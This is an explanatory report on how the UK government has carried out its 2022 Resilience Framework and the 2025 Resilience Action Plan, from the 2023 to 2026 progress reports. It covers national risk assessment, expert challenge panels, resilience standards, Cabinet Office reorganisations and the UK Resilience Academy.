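# Progress reports on the UK Government Resilience Framework, 2023 to 2026

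## The 2022 Framework, its deadlines and the reports on it

The UK Government Resilience Framework is a plan, running to 2030, for strengthening how the United Kingdom prepares for and responds to emergencies such as floods, pandemics, power failures and terrorist attacks. The UK Government promised a resilience strategy in its 2021 review of security and foreign policy, and published the Framework on 19 December 2022, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister. The Framework is a policy paper and creates no legal duties. It contains commitments, some due by 2025 and others by 2030, and the progress reports are the main public record of whether the government kept them. The reports need careful reading because the government writes them about its own work, a different party took office partway through, and the layout changed between the first report and the next.

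### How the UK prepares for emergencies

Planning starts from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document in which the government compares the most serious acute risks to the country by their likelihood and the harm they would do. For each risk, officials and outside experts write a reasonable worst-case scenario for planners to prepare for. It describes the worst form the risk could plausibly take, excluding very unlikely variations. As the UK Government (2023) explained in its first progress report, the assessment covers a representative range of risks rather than every possible one. This is enough to plan from because many different emergencies have the same consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of essential services. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the assessment.

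An acute risk is a particular event, such as a flood or an attack. A chronic risk gradually weakens the economy, society or security. Climate change is a chronic risk, and the floods and wildfires it makes more frequent are acute ones.

Each risk in the NSRA is assigned to a lead government department, which must assess it, plan for it and lead the response. For a national power cut, that is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Lead departments can manage most crises through their own structures. In the most serious cases, according to UK Government guidance on crisis management, the Cabinet Office (the department at the centre of government) coordinates the response through meetings in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). The model is weakest for whole-system risks, whose effects would reach most of government and society at once. The UK Government acknowledged in the Framework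 that it had understood the risk of pandemic flu before Covid-19 but had treated it as a health emergency, so little planning took place outside health care.

Local bodies deal with most emergencies, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets out their duties. Under Part 1 of the Act, "Category 1" responders, including the emergency services, councils and some NHS bodies, must plan for emergencies and carry out those plans. "Category 2" responders, such as utility and transport companies, must cooperate and share information. In England and Wales these organisations plan together in local resilience forums (LRFs), one for each police force area. There are 38 in England and four in Wales. Part 2 allows the government to make temporary emergency laws before Parliament has scrutinised them. In the Framework, the government accepted that its own departments should have formal duties too, and undertook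 to develop proposals for these, particularly for departments' work with LRFs.

Because of devolution, the Framework applies mainly to England and to matters reserved to the UK government. Scotland has three regional resilience partnerships, Northern Ireland has three emergency preparedness groups, and the devolved governments lead on devolved matters such as flood defence. A single emergency can involve both reserved and devolved matters. The Framework gives the example of an energy failure, where energy policy is reserved but the effect of a power cut on schools is devolved.

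### Principles, themes and deadlines

The Framework has three principles: everyone involved should share an understanding of the risks, prevention should come before cure wherever possible, and resilience is a task for the "whole of society", including businesses, charities and households. Ministers argued for prevention partly on financial grounds, saying that it costs less than relying on crisis response alone. The commitments fall under six themes: risk, responsibility and accountability, partnerships, communities, investment, and skills.

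In Annex B the government listed five actions already under way, including a refresh of the NSRA and the creation of a Head of Resilience. It then listed the actions due by 2025.

| Theme | Action due by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk | Clarify who in government is responsible for each NSRA risk |
| Risk | Survey the public every year on risk, resilience and preparedness |
| Risk | Introduce an annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience |
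| Risk | Develop a Social Vulnerability Index, a measure of how risks affect different communities and vulnerable groups |
| Responsibility and accountability | Expand the use of standards and assurance in the public sector |
| Responsibility and accountability | Run a pilot of reforms to strengthen LRFs in England |
| Partnerships | Enlarge the groups of outside experts who inform the NSRA |
| Communities | Give LRFs and local partners in England better guidance on working with vulnerable groups |
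| Skills | Deliver a UK Resilience Academy, built out of the Emergency Planning College |
| Skills | Deliver a training and skills pathway for people who work in resilience |
| Skills | Revive the National Exercising Programme, which tests plans in simulated emergencies |

That makes eleven commitments, but elsewhere in the Framework the government said it expected to complete twelve by 2025, and it did not identify the twelfth. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2025" could mean before the start or the end of that year. For three of the items, ministers set an earlier deadline in the executive summary than in the annex. They committed to making the first annual statement, launching the Academy and appointing the Head of Resilience "in the next year", which would have been 2023.

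The government set a 2030 deadline for nine further items. The largest were to strengthen local resilience forums (LRFs) across England, to introduce resilience standards for private companies where none existed, and to create common standards for critical national infrastructure (CNI), the assets and services, such as energy and water, whose loss would seriously harm the country. The government also promised to review existing regulation, give companies better guidance, coordinate its own spending on resilience, and advise community groups and householders on investing in their own preparedness.

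Ministers could hardly fail to meet some of the 2030 commitments as worded. On LRF funding, they promised only to "consider options". In the chapter on risk, they promised to make public communication about risk more relevant and accessible, but in Annex B they promised only to "develop proposals" for doing so.

### From the Framework to the Resilience Action Plan

The government published its first progress report, the 2023 implementation update, on 4 December 2023, the same day as the first annual statement to Parliament. Labour won a general election in July 2024, and the new minister responsible, Pat McFadden, announced a review of resilience that month. The review, which also responded to the public inquiries into Covid-19 and the Grenfell Tower fire, led to the Resilience Action Plan of 8 July 2025. In a written statement that day, *UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, McFadden (2025)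 described the plan as "this government's strategic approach to resilience". The Cabinet Office published the first report on the new plan, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), on 14 July 2026.

There appears to have been no progress report for 2024. The Framework's official web page, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Framework* (2022), carries only the 2023 update and has not changed since the day that update came out. The Action Plan followed nineteen months after the update, a gap that includes the whole year before the first deadlines.

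The Action Plan has taken the Framework's place in practice but did not formally replace it. The UK Government (2025) named the Framework only in the plan's annex on evidence, as one of the previous government's documents that the review had considered. It added that it had taken account of "extant commitments" from the Framework, but it did not list them or say which ones it was keeping. The new government neither withdrew nor restated the 2030 goals, and it set its own objectives for "this Parliament", which must end by 2029. The Cabinet Office did not mention the Framework in the 2026 implementation report.

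### What the reports count as progress

The 2023 implementation update groups its entries under the three principles and then by theme, in lists headed "key progress". It gives no entry a rating such as complete, on track or late, and it does not list missed actions. Readers have to search for each of the eleven actions to find out how it stood. The update does not mention the Social Vulnerability Index by name, which could mean that officials had postponed it, had renamed it or had nothing to report yet.

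The lists also include many things the government had not promised in Annex B, such as a plant biosecurity strategy, a summit on food and farming, and a new contract for emergency deliveries of medical products. The AI Safety Summit of November 2023 appears twice. Most of the figures the government gave are counts of activity, such as 245 civil servants trained in the foundations of crisis response and more than 500 data sources mapped or brought into the National Situation Centre, which gathers data for crisis management. These figures are useful, but they cannot show whether the country would cope better with an emergency.

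The UK Government admitted in the Action Plan that no common method existed for measuring national resilience overall. It promised to develop a baseline, partly to judge whether the plan was working. The section of the 2026 implementation report on this work lists only a narrower measure, an index of cyber resilience for critical national infrastructure, with a pilot due during 2026.

That report follows the Action Plan's three objectives: to assess continuously how resilient the UK is, to enable the whole of society to act, and to strengthen the public sector's own system. It again has no status ratings, and it sometimes presents promises as achievements. The Cabinet Office counted having "committed to" a home defence exercise in 2027 and a Transport Resilience Strategy in 2026 among the things the government "has" done. In the foreword, the Security Minister cited "publishing a Transport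 Resilience Strategy" as action already taken, although the body of the report lists it as a future publication.

Because the headings changed, readers cannot match the 2022 list item by item to the 2026 tables. For example, in 2022 the UK Government committed to enlarging the expert groups behind the NSRA. It suggested that it might do this partly by creating a risk-focused sub-group of the UK Resilience Forum, which brings together national and local government, businesses and charities. In the 2023 update, the government reported that the Deputy Prime Minister had chaired two meetings of the Forum that year, but did not mention the sub-group. In the Action Plan, ministers promised to "establish a strategic resilience forum" with much the same membership. The Cabinet Office then announced in July 2026 that the UK Resilience Forum would hold its "inaugural meeting" that autumn.

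These entries do not show whether the old forum had lapsed, whether the new one is a different body with the same name, or what became of the sub-group. The 2026 entry on expert advice for the NSRA is under a different objective from the entry on the Forum, so readers now have to look in two places to follow a single line from 2022.

In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called for a single national resilience strategy with clear responsibilities, common standards and measurable objectives, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

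### The Cabinet Office units behind the plan

The government has reorganised the team responsible for resilience twice. For more than two decades the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, handled both long-term preparation and crisis response. In August 2022 Kit Malthouse, then the minister for resilience, announced that the government would split this work between two teams, and the Cabinet Office did so in September. The COBR Unit took over the response to acute emergencies. The other team, called the Resilience Directorate by the time the Framework was published, took on risk assessment, prevention and preparation. It was also responsible for leading the Framework's implementation.

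The Emergency Planning College, on its EPC Resilience website, attributed the split to the growing complexity of the emergencies the country might face. The UK Government wrote in the Framework that it wanted a team dedicated to preventing and reducing risks "rather than only dealing with the consequences of crises". A year later, it judged that the split had brought "more stability and capacity for both tasks".

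In 2025 the Cabinet Office reunited the two halves as the COBR Directorate. The merger prompted a parliamentary question in January 2026 about who was responsible for implementing the Action Plan now that the Resilience Directorate had been disbanded. Jarvis (2026), in *Emergencies*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the COBR Directorate coordinated resilience, civil contingencies planning and crisis management. He wrote that the merger would put every phase of the crisis management cycle under a single director, and that it suited the department's plans for a "specialist, smaller and more strategic centre". In its 2026 report, the Cabinet Office added that the new directorate supported "a pivot to practical delivery".

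The first reorganisation separated prevention from emergency response, and the second combined them. With separate teams, prevention has its own staff, who are less likely to be diverted to an emergency. A single team removes the handover between planners and responders, but the director responsible for the long-term programme must also manage the next storm or cyber attack. Both arrangements are defensible, but neither Jarvis nor the Cabinet Office explained why the benefits that the government claimed for separation in 2023 no longer justified it.

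Ministerial oversight also changed, but the government has described the change in two different ways. In 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, chaired a new sub-committee on resilience within the National Security Council. In a July 2025 update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) wrote that the Prime Minister had "established" the National Security Council (Resilience) in July 2024, but in the Action Plan, published the same day, it wrote "re-established". This committee oversees delivery of the Action Plan, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records.

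On 21 July 2026, a week after the implementation report came out, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised the centre of government again. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) listed the units leaving the Cabinet Office, and the COBR Directorate was not among them.

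## National risk assessment and outside challenge to it

Departments and local forums prepare for the scenarios in the NSRA, so a mistake there can spread into plans across the country. A House of Lords committee read a restricted version of the assessment and concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that it was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it" (House of Lords, 2021). The government has since promised to improve the method and have more outside experts question the results.

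### From a proposed risk to a planning scenario

Officials decide which risks to include after consulting specialists in the UK and devolved governments, scientists, independent experts and practitioners. The lead government department for each risk then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario and gives it two scores.

The likelihood score runs from 1, for a chance below 0.2%, to 5, for a chance above 25%. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), departments estimate this chance over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for malicious threats such as cyber attacks, because these change faster. In 2019 departments used a single year, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which drew on a review of that year's method. For malicious threats, officials weighed the attackers' intent and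 capability and the target's vulnerability.

The impact score also runs from 1 to 5. Departments consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe harms drive the overall score. In the 2020 register, the top level corresponded to more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or more than £10 billion of economic damage.

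Panels of experts then review the department's work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, their role in the 2023 assessment was to add to or refine the information, identify areas of uncertainty, help resolve inconsistent impact scores, improve how departments explain impacts, and point out long-term trends. This role lets them question a score but does not give them the power to change it.

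Government planners and local forums receive the classified assessment. They also receive the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which set out what they should be ready for, and guidance on applying both documents locally. The Cabinet Office is building a digital version of the assessment, the Risk and Insight Navigator, which lets users explore how risks connect. In mid-2025 only Cabinet Office teams could use it, but tests were under way to extend it to other departments. Everyone else has the public register, which contains 95 entries in 2026.

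### Pandemics as a test of the method

Before Covid-19, the government based its pandemic scenario on influenza. In its 2017 register, it projected "100 fatalities" from a new infectious disease, a figure the House of Lords committee contrasted with the toll of Covid-19.

By December 2023, the UK Government reported that it was preparing for all five routes by which a disease can spread: the respiratory system, carriers such as mosquitoes and ticks, touch, food or water, and sex or blood. The route matters to planners because closing schools might slow a respiratory disease but would do little to slow one spread by contaminated water.

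The 2026 register includes a pandemic of "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a pathogen nobody has yet identified. The UK Government estimates its likelihood at 5% to 25%, rates its impact as catastrophic, and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Planners who rely on the register still get a single figure for illness, although the government adds that the true share could be higher or lower.

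The response plans have lagged behind the assessment. In its July 2025 update on the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) reported that the Department of Health and Social Care was still finishing its plan for diseases spread by the respiratory route, the most familiar of the five transmission routes. Officials intended to adapt the plan to the other four afterwards. The government had said eighteen months earlier that it was preparing for all five.

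### What the reviewers wanted changed

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 risk assessment method. The Academy interviewed people who manage risks in government and industry, and studied 17 examples of practice, including Shell's use of long-range scenarios in business planning. It warned against relying too heavily on a single scenario, because one risk can take many forms, each with its own likelihood and harm. A department that scores only one of them may understate the total danger. The method also seemed to assume that preparing for the worst case would work for smaller, more probable events, and the Academy could not tell whether departments were aware of that assumption.

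The Royal Academy of Engineering made 13 recommendations, including a range of scenarios for each risk, a separate process for chronic risks, updates at a pace that suits each risk, and outside experts at every stage. The most radical was to trial a chart that plots a risk's impact against the country's preparedness for it instead of against its likelihood.

Ministers relied on this work in the Framework, where they described the review as the most substantial since the NSRA began. However, the UK Government called the Academy's review "semi-independent" in its reply to the Lords committee.

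The Covid-19 Inquiry raised the same weakness in its first report, in July 2024. It recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios towards a wider range, and taking account of combined risks, long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to COVID inquiry module*, Paul Taylor, an Academy trustee, said the Inquiry had highlighted "strategic flaws" in the assessment.

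The government accepted much of the criticism but kept the worst-case scenario. In its July 2025 reply, it promised to review the method from late that year and consider how to give other scenarios more prominence. It had also begun work with the engineers on a pilot of their alternative approach, about four years after they proposed it. In its 2026 implementation report, the Cabinet Office did not mention the pilot in the entries on risk assessment and still described the NSRA as setting out one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

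### Rolling updates and multiple scenarios

The government has delivered rolling updates to its national risk assessment, which it used to redo in full every two years. In 2023 it reported that departments could now update risks more often if necessary, and by 2025 the Cabinet Office was running several cycles of updates a year. The public sees the results later, when the government publishes a new edition of the National Risk Register, as it did in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026. In the latest edition, the government raised the impact of losing drinking water to catastrophic, after further analysis pointed to much greater effects on essential services.

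Multiple scenarios have been harder to deliver, partly because the UK Government made a narrower commitment than the reviewers proposed. In 2022 it undertook to use several scenarios only where different forms of a risk needed significantly different planning or responses. The 2023 register included such variations, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023). The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, so most published risks still appear in one form. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how to consider multiple scenarios and expected to make changes from 2027, five years after ministers listed this reform among actions "already" under way.

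### When the expert panels began

Outside experts reviewed the NSRA before the Framework existed. The engineers found independent groups challenging the final scores in 2019, and the Home Office's *2022 HOSAC Member Biographies* (2022) names a Professor Rogers as chair of a behavioural science group for the assessment. The UK Government therefore promised in December 2022 to enlarge its advisory groups. A year later, it said it would launch a "systematic" expert advisory programme in early 2024.

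None of the progress reports gives a launch date for the external challenge programme. The minister's foreword to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published that January, states that the government had brought in external experts to examine the classified assessments. According to the July 2025 reply to the Inquiry, groups on human welfare, behavioural science, security and essential services had advised on updates "earlier this year". The programme was therefore working by early 2025, but there is no published evidence that it started on time.

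The government gave two different accounts on the same day of how many advisory panels were challenging its risk assessment. The Action Plan said that "eight standing advisory panels", each with an independent chair, provided the challenge. In its reply to the Inquiry, the government said it had set up five groups and expected the other three to be ready by early 2026. The reply is more detailed and probably more accurate, which suggests that the Action Plan counted three panels that were not yet ready. The 2026 implementation report confirms that panels with independent chairs review the risks, but does not say how many there are.

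Panel members come from industry, local bodies, charities and universities, and some are specialists within government. The guide to the 2026 register does not list their names, but some are identified elsewhere. The Home Office's *HOSAC and Associate Member Biographies as of 07032026* (2026), for example, records that Professor Vandrevala joined the behavioural science group in 2024. The government has not included the panels' advice in its progress reports or promised to publish it. Much of the material is classified, but even a summary of how often departments changed a score after a challenge would help outsiders judge whether the panels make a difference.

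### Chronic risks and artificial intelligence

The engineers wanted a separate process for chronic risks because a slow decline does not fit a scenario built around one event. The government removed these risks from the 2023 register and promised more detail on its new analysis in 2024. It published its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) in July 2025, with 26 risks under seven themes, from security to the economy. The public version is based on a classified document and includes guidance for policymakers and businesses. Departments must now show how chronic risks affect the acute risks they own, which partly meets the Inquiry's request to consider the two together.

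The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk. Its 2023 update listed threats from AI systems among the country's longer-term challenges, and its *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a section on the effects of AI's use and capability. When asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide published that July describes several new entries, including cyber attacks on water and failures of digital systems, but none about loss of control. It presents AI as able to make other risks worse, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The Cabinet Office's 2026 implementation report has one paragraph on AI and other new technology, covering the economy, jobs, cyber attacks and the effect of deepfakes on public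 trust.

### Measuring who is most vulnerable

In 2022, ministers promised to develop a measure of socio-economic resilience by 2025 that would cover how risks affect different communities and vulnerable groups. The UK Government called this a "Measure for Social Vulnerability" when it announced the Framework. The closest thing it has produced is the Risk Vulnerability Tool, which the National Situation Centre built with the Office for National Statistics. The tool estimates how many people a given emergency would affect disproportionately and shows where they live.

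The tool can capture differences that a single general measure could not, because vulnerability depends on the emergency. Someone without a car may be safe in a heatwave but unable to leave a flooded area, while someone in a top-floor flat may be safe from flooding but at risk in a heatwave. By mid-2025 all officials and ministers in the UK and devolved governments could use the tool, and the government later tested it in the national pandemic exercise.

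The tool fulfils only part of the promise. It covers only selected risks, and it counts the people who may suffer more from them without measuring how well a community could cope or recover. In July 2025 the government had yet to extend it to local responders, who would have to find and help those people. The government has not said that the tool replaces the promised measure, and its plan for a wider baseline of national resilience, with indicators such as community capacity, suggests that this measure is still missing.

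### Testing whether the government is ready

A department can assess a risk well and still be unprepared for it. In 2023, the government began checking preparedness separately by assessing the capabilities that many emergencies require, such as caring for casualties and dealing with contaminated ground. This work became the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of whether the government could handle the worst-case scenarios.

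For the 2026 assessment, the government used a dedicated red team for the first time, with support from the Government Office for Science. Red teaming means using structured criticism to find flaws in a plan or judgement. The Cabinet Office reported that the sessions covered all 23 response capabilities and that it was now addressing "systemic findings", but did not say what those were or how many capabilities fell short. Because the exercise tests capabilities against scenarios from the NSRA, it could give a good result for a plan that prepares for the wrong version of a risk.

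The government created independent panels on whole-system risks instead of the independent statutory body that the Inquiry had recommended. Each panel is to have a chair from outside government, and its members will read plans, interview officials and recommend improvements. Unlike the NSRA panels' advice, their conclusions should be published, along with an account of what the government did in response, unless security prevents it.

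The panels were due to start work in April 2026. The Cabinet Office and the UK Resilience Academy ran a pilot in December 2025, but in July 2026 the Cabinet Office still wrote of refining the process "ahead of launching the full programme". It gave no new start date and did not name the risk used in the pilot.

### Who owns a risk and who checks the owner

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, published its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* in the week the Framework came out. It argued that the government did not sufficiently separate owning a risk, overseeing its management and checking that the work was good enough. It proposed a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which advises on climate policy and reports to Parliament. A year later, the Centre's *Response to the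 National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023) welcomed the expert programme but again called for an institute, which it wanted Parliament to establish by law.

Ownership of risks has become clearer in some respects. Ministers had promised to clarify responsibilities for each NSRA risk by 2025, and to have clear ownership of all risks, including catastrophic ones, by 2030. In August 2023 they published a revised list of which department leads at each stage of an emergency. The list is organised by broad type of emergency, whereas the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted the register itself to name the department or team responsible for each risk. In 2025 the government also promised to publish what it expects of lead departments and to make them account for their work in their annual reports.

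The Cabinet Office now leads on each of the most serious risks, known as whole-system risks, jointly with the department responsible. It also helps to chair the boards that review the plans for these risks, and has written central plans of its own. This should prevent planning from being confined to one department, as pandemic planning was to the health department, but it means that the Cabinet Office oversees work it has partly done itself.

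The government accepts part of the Centre's case. In the Action Plan, the Cabinet Office compared its system with a standard model in which departments check their own work, a central body checks the departments, and internal auditors provide a further check. It acknowledged that it had only begun to introduce the audit element. Its remedy was red teaming by the Government Office for Science, which is part of government. The whole-system panels will have outside chairs, but the Cabinet Office instructs the UK Resilience Academy to convene them and receives their recommendations. The National Audit Office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee are more independent, but they must also examine the rest of public spending.

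Ministers rejected a statutory body partly because the government "can not outsource" responsibility for its plans. This does not address the Centre's proposal, which was for an outside body to scrutinise the plans rather than write them. The government's stronger argument is that departments know their own sectors. An energy department can judge how a power cut would unfold better than a distant assessor can. That is a good reason for the department to make the first assessment, but not for the government to control the checks as well.

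## Standards, training and the UK Resilience Academy

In the Framework, the UK Government promised to set standards for what organisations such as departments, councils and water companies "should do, should have and should be able to do", so that their readiness for emergencies could be checked. It argued that without such checks, the people responsible for a risk could not reliably know whether their arrangements would work.

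| Who the standards are for | Framework deadline | Legal force | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operators | 2030 | Voluntary, alongside existing laws for each sector | No common standards in the July 2026 report |
| Other private companies | 2030 | Voluntary, with regulation possible in priority cases | Guidance and training instead of new standards |
| Local resilience forums | 2025, as part of wider public sector standards | No new legal duties | Revised edition due between October and December 2026 |
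| Lead government departments | 2025, as part of wider public sector standards | Guidance, with annual reporting promised | Refreshed expectations due between October and December 2026 |
| Individual staff | No separate deadline | Voluntary | New leadership standards available since 29 July 2026 |

### Why most of the standards are voluntary

Ministers said they were limiting regulation because many sectors already had a lot of it, companies differed in size and in the risks they faced, and the government did not want rules that cost more than they were worth or stifled innovation. The government would consider compulsory standards only for the highest-priority risks and for the most important sectors that had no regulation yet. These standards might cover risk assessment, contingency planning and data sharing. Existing regulation also had gaps. Aviation, for example, had extensive rules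 on security, but only some of the largest organisations had to meet rules on resilience.

Infrastructure operators already had some legal obligations. *Building resilience a top priority for the UK* (2022), a note on the Framework by the law firm HSF Kramer, cited the Security of Network & Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover the computer systems behind essential services.

In *Commission welcomes resilience framework*, the National Infrastructure Commission, then the government's adviser on infrastructure, welcomed the promise of standards as a response to its 2020 advice. That advice, as quoted by the UK Government, had gone further, calling for a legal requirement for ministers to publish resilience standards every five years for energy, water, digital, road and rail services. Such a requirement would have made it harder for a later government to let the work lapse.

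Voluntary standards work best when companies have their own reasons to prepare. A power cut costs a network operator money, but much of the harm falls on other people. The UK Government acknowledged in the Action Plan that companies might follow their commercial interests without recognising how far the public depended on them. It also said that it had few legal powers to intervene quickly outside heavily regulated sectors. It is considering new powers in its review of the Civil Contingencies Act, which is due to report in March 2027. Meanwhile, it promised binding rules in narrower areas, including through a cyber security bill and oversight of the most critical suppliers to financial firms.

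### From common infrastructure standards to a map

The UK Government says that during 2023 the departments responsible for each infrastructure sector assessed its security and resilience themselves, but it did not publish the results. Officials also mapped critical assets and functions through the Criticalities Process. They used this work to build the CNI Knowledge Base, an interactive map of how the 13 infrastructure sectors depend on one another. The map can show, for example, that a data centre or transport hub relies on a single source of power. It should help officials to foresee knock-on failures such as the one in March 2025, when a fire at the North Hyde electricity substation led to the closure of Heathrow airport.

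The Action Plan changed ministers' promise from creating common standards to mapping the many that already existed across the UK, making sure that sectors were meeting them, and filling any gaps. This could be more useful than a common standard, which would have to be loose enough to fit both a hospital and a gas pipeline. However, the government did not say whether it had dropped the 2030 commitment.

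The Cabinet Office's July 2026 report included neither the Knowledge Base nor the mapping of standards. It listed narrower work, such as a strategy for cyber security in the energy sector and the actions that followed the North Hyde fire. Some mapping seems to have continued, however. In March 2026, Eleanor Parker, the UK Resilience Academy's head of training and curriculum, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that a Cabinet Office team was updating its methods for identifying critical infrastructure (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026).

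For other companies, the Action Plan offers guidance, more training and a business section on the government's Prepare website. Matt Boughton of the Local Government Association told the same committee that he did not think companies knew the website's guidance well. In the Framework, the government also expected a proposed audit regulator to make company directors publish statements on their firms' resilience. Neither the 2023 update nor the 2026 report mentions these statements.

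### Standards for forums, staff and departments

An earlier version of the forum standards, the Cabinet Office's *National Resilience Standards* (2019), covered subjects from governance and risk assessment to training, exercises and business continuity. It distinguished what the law required of forums from good practice and from "leading" practice, meaning what the best forums did. Forums use the standards to assess themselves. The UK Government's web page for the standards, *National Resilience Standards for Local Resilience Forums (LRFs)*, states that they create no new duties for emergency responders.

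In 2022 the government said it would consider making these standards law. In its 2026 entry on them, it promises an updated edition but does not mention their legal status. The update includes a draft standard on the "human aspects" of emergencies, and officials were reviewing comments on this draft at the time of the UK Government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026). By the time of the UK Government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), the deadline for the whole update was the last quarter of the year.

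Other bodies can give voluntary standards more force. The Fire Standards Board's *Emergency Preparedness and Resilience Fire Standard* (2026) lists what fire and rescue services "must" do, beginning with aligning to all the relevant forum standards. A council or utility company in the same forum may have no equivalent instruction. The government is also introducing peer reviews of forums, which should add an outside check to their self-assessments.

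The National Occupational Standards describe the skills individuals need for particular jobs. The Workforce Development Trust, a skills organisation, developed the first set for resilience and emergencies under the Cabinet Office and timed it to fit the opening of the Academy, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *UK emergency planning boosted with new Resilience and Emergencies standards*. In its 2026 report, the Cabinet Office promised four more standards by July of that year. The Academy met that date with a set on strategic leadership, Markson (2026) reported on 29 July in *Senior officials asked to upskill on resilience competencies*.

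Employers can use the new standards to recruit and assess senior staff, according to Skills for Health's *UK Resilience Academy publishes new standards for resilient leadership* (2026). They are not required to use them. CIR Magazine's *UKRA publishes new resilience guidance* reported that departments, agencies and devolved administrations were still exploring how to adopt the standards. The Cabinet Office wrote that the occupational standards had already had a "demonstrable" effect locally. It mentioned case studies from Newcastle City Council, Northumbria's resilience forum and an NHS trust, but did not describe the effect in any of them.

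The refreshed expectations for lead government departments had the same September deadline as the forum standards. They are to explain how departments should plan for and respond to their risks, what good work looks like and how the Cabinet Office will help. The Government Office for Science is to add advice on using scientific evidence. Departments have separate guidance on keeping their own organisations running, which the UK Government updated in February 2025.

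These expectations are weaker than the formal duties for departments that ministers had in mind in 2022. A department that ignores guidance may have to explain why in its annual report, whereas councils are legally required to plan for emergencies.

### How the Academy developed

The UK Resilience Academy grew out of the Emergency Planning College, the Cabinet Office's training centre for emergency planners. The Framework proposed extending the College's work to infrastructure companies, charities and the finance sector. The Academy would also give the public simple advice and lead a network of training bodies that included the College of Policing and the Defence Academy.

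Ministers first planned to launch the Academy in 2023, but they did not start a survey of training needs until October of that year. In December 2023 they gave the commitment as "by 2025" and were still holding events around the country to test seven proposed subjects: emergency planning, crisis management, exercising, strategic prevention, organisational resilience, personal resilience and citizen preparedness. Serco (2025), the contractor that runs the Academy, announced its official launch on 30 April 2025, well over a year after the first target date. The launch met the second target only if "by 2025" meant by the end of that year.

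Serco had already worked with the Cabinet Office on the College for 15 years. The Cabinet Office extended Serco's contract to 2028 so that the company could turn the College into the Academy, according to GovCon Exec's *Cabinet Office Extends Serco Contract to Set Up UK Resilience Academy*. Rosehanna Chowdhury, previously the director for resilience and recovery at the housing and local government ministry, became the Academy's chief executive in September 2025, according to WiredGov's *Key appointment announced for UK Resilience Academy* (2025).

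The Academy also receives money from departments that buy its services. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *SAGE Resilience Exercise* (2025) is a notice of a contract to test SAGE, which gives ministers scientific advice in emergencies. The department awarded the contract without competition because it regarded the Academy as "an extension of Cabinet Office". According to a 2026 notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, the reason for another award without competition was that Serco is the Academy's only provider. The 2026 implementation report does not give the Academy's budget or the share that comes from fees.

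Besides training, the Academy leads the revision of the occupational standards and convenes the expert panels on whole-system risks. Close contact between trainers and the people who write the standards should keep courses relevant, but it also gives Serco a commercial interest in standards that create demand for training. The Workforce Development Trust's role in drafting the standards reduces the risk that this interest will shape them.

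### What the Academy teaches and how many people it reaches

The Academy teaches emergency leadership, the methods behind the National Security Risk Assessment, and how to build resilience into an organisation's work. Parker told the Lords committee that the Academy's courses train people to trace the consequences of an emergency through to what those affected will need. Planners who work this way depend less on having predicted the right event, such as a flu pandemic. The Academy also runs exercises for clients. According to Simpson (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre recognised it as a provider of cyber incident exercises in May 2026.

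The Action Plan described the Academy's courses as open to everyone in the UK. Parker said that, in practice, the Academy's main audience is people who already work in resilience and emergencies. She expected them to share what they learned with charities and communities in their own areas.

Figures for the number of students are hard to reconcile. In the foreword to the Action Plan, the Cabinet Office gave the Academy's reach as a maximum, "up to 4,000 people" a year, but the main text forecast a minimum, "over 4,000" in the first year. Serco's *Building national resilience*, an undated web page, gives a total of more than 8,000 people trained and exercised each year, including those who study online. That total may include people the government did not count, or the page may date from before the Academy opened. If the College was already reaching 8,000 people, a target of 4,000 would not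 be an expansion. The 2026 report gives no attendance figure, so it does not show whether the Academy met its first-year target.

Parker said in her evidence that several documents define good practice, but that nobody necessarily requires organisations to train and exercise together to achieve it. More places on courses would not solve this problem. Asked for one recommendation, she wanted incentives for Category 1 and Category 2 responders to train and exercise together, with more attention to the senior leaders who can release staff and money. At the same session, Mfon Akpan of the National Audit Office said that the government had reported uneven capabilities between local areas. Voluntary training could widen those differences if the organisations that most need it can least spare staff.

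### Crisis training for civil servants

The Cabinet Office launched its Crisis Management Excellence Programme in May 2023, combining courses with exercises and a network for sharing experience. It expected the number of civil servants trained in the foundations of crisis response to rise from 245 in December 2023 to 690 by the end of March 2024. By July 2026 the programme had trained more than 4,500 civil servants, including over 155 permanent secretaries and directors general, the most senior officials in the civil service, and ministers had also taken part.

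The Action Plan sets a target of training more than 9,000 civil servants "over the course of this parliament", which began in July 2024. The figure of 4,500 covers everyone trained since 2023, so the programme is halfway to the target only if the government counts people trained before the election.

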